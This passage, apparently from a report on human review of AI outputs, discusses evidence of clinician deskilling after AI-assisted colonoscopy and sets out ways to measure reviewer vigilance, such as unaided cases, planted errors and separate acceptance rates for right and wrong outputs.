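Reviewers can improve with practice. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did, and eventually performed as well without the AI's evidence as with it. Doctors worry about the opposite effect, deskilling, where people who rely on a system get worse at working without it. Sánchez searched for studies of clinicians and found only one with direct evidence of deskilling.

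*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI became part of routine practice. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
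| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Found a cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for differences between patients. It occurred at all four centres, although The Hospitalist reports that its size varied greatly between them.

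The drop may have involved mainly less dangerous growths. Among patients with an adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Multiplying those figures by the share of patients with an adenoma gives about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. The numbers are too small to confirm this, and there were too few cancers to show any effect.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Sánchez notes that the patients, the season or some other trend could have changed between the two periods. According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, after introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. If so, doctors weren't saving the AI for their harder patients, but the random assignment doesn't make the two periods comparable.

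The doctors may instead have become less vigilant. Someone used to an alert may search less actively without one, even if they can still recognise an adenoma as well as before. Over three months, doctors with thousands of procedures behind them seem more likely to have changed a habit than to have lost an ability.

To separate these explanations, researchers could check for seasonal change over the same months at centres that had not adopted AI. They could also give doctors a scored test with recorded colonoscopies, where the doctors know they have to search. Doctors who had lost only vigilance should do as well as before on the test, while those who had lost skill should do worse and need practice to recover.

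The choice of measure also affects which changes in skill a study can detect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, uses the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a standard measure in Norway's national registry. This measure would not show a change in how often doctors find only smaller polyps.

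### What to measure in a working system

An organisation can track how well reviewers perform without AI by withholding its output on a small random share of items until the reviewer has answered. Random selection keeps these items as difficult, on average, as the rest. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 unaided cases in each period, by the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing display orders. The Polish doctors averaged 76 unaided cases each over both periods combined, so an organisation with similar numbers could detect a decline of this size in a team but not in one doctor. Comparing the results with those of reviewers who have never used the AI, on similar items, would help to rule out other causes.

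Planted errors (deliberately wrong outputs on items with known answers) test whether reviewers still catch mistakes. They need to resemble the system's real mistakes. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, so a test made up of swapped digits would greatly overestimate how many mistakes reviewers catch. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who meet many of them will come to think the AI is worse than it is. In medicine, someone has to remove each planted error before it can affect a patient.

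The organisation also needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. They accept 87.5% of outputs overall. If they later accept 80% of the wrong ones, the overall rate rises only to 89.5%, and a manager watching that figure would probably miss the change. To calculate the separate rates, the organisation needs true answers for a random sample of items, including those where reviewer and AI agreed, because an audit of disagreements alone can't find the mistakes they share.

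Together, these measurements can help to distinguish the possible causes of a decline:

| What has changed | Accuracy without AI | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check less when they see an output | about the same | same or higher | higher |
| Reviewers trust the AI less | about the same | lower | lower |
| Reviewers have lost skill | lower | same or higher | higher |

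These are expected patterns, and in practice the changes may overlap. Lost vigilance can lower reviewers' accuracy when they work without AI and so look like lost skill, which a scored test can help rule out. If reviewers do well on the test but miss more planted errors every month, retraining them on the task is unlikely to help. They need a lighter workload or a display that gives them a reason to check the AI's output.
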